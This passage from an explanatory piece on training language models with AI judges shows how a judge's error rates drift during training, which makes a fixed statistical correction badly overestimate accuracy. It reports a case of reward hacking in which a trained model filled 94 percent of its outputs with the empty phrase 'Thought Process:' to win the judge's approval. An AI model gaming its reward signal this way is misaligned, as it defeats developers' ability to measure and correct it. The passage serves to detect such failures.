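A developer who spends all the trusted labels before training can't tell whether the correction still works afterward. Suppose a developer measures a specificity of 0.68 before training, and it falls to 0.17 as the model improves, matching the gap between weaker and stronger models in the study of AI judges described earlier. If sensitivity is 0.9 throughout and half the trained model's answers are right, the judge will accept 86.5 percent of them. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates would then give

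$$\frac{0.865 + 0.68 - 1}{0.9 + 0.68 - 1} \approx 0.94$$

The developer would conclude that 94 percent of the answers were right when the true figure was 50.

Training can also produce errors that were too rare to appear in the original sample. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with an AI judge that accepted empty phrases that often begin explanations. Eventually, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A random sample of its earlier answers would probably have contained few or no such outputs, so the judge's measured error rate would not have revealed the problem.

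El Mansouri and colleagues leave re-estimating error rates during training to future work. A developer can already do a simple version by reserving some trusted labels for each of several training stages and using them to check a random sample of the answers the current model was rewarded for. If all 100 answers in a sample are correct, probably fewer than 3 percent of the rewarded answers at that stage are wrong. If many are wrong, the developer can stop training, repair the checker, or alternate it with a more reliable one, as Egashira and colleagues did.
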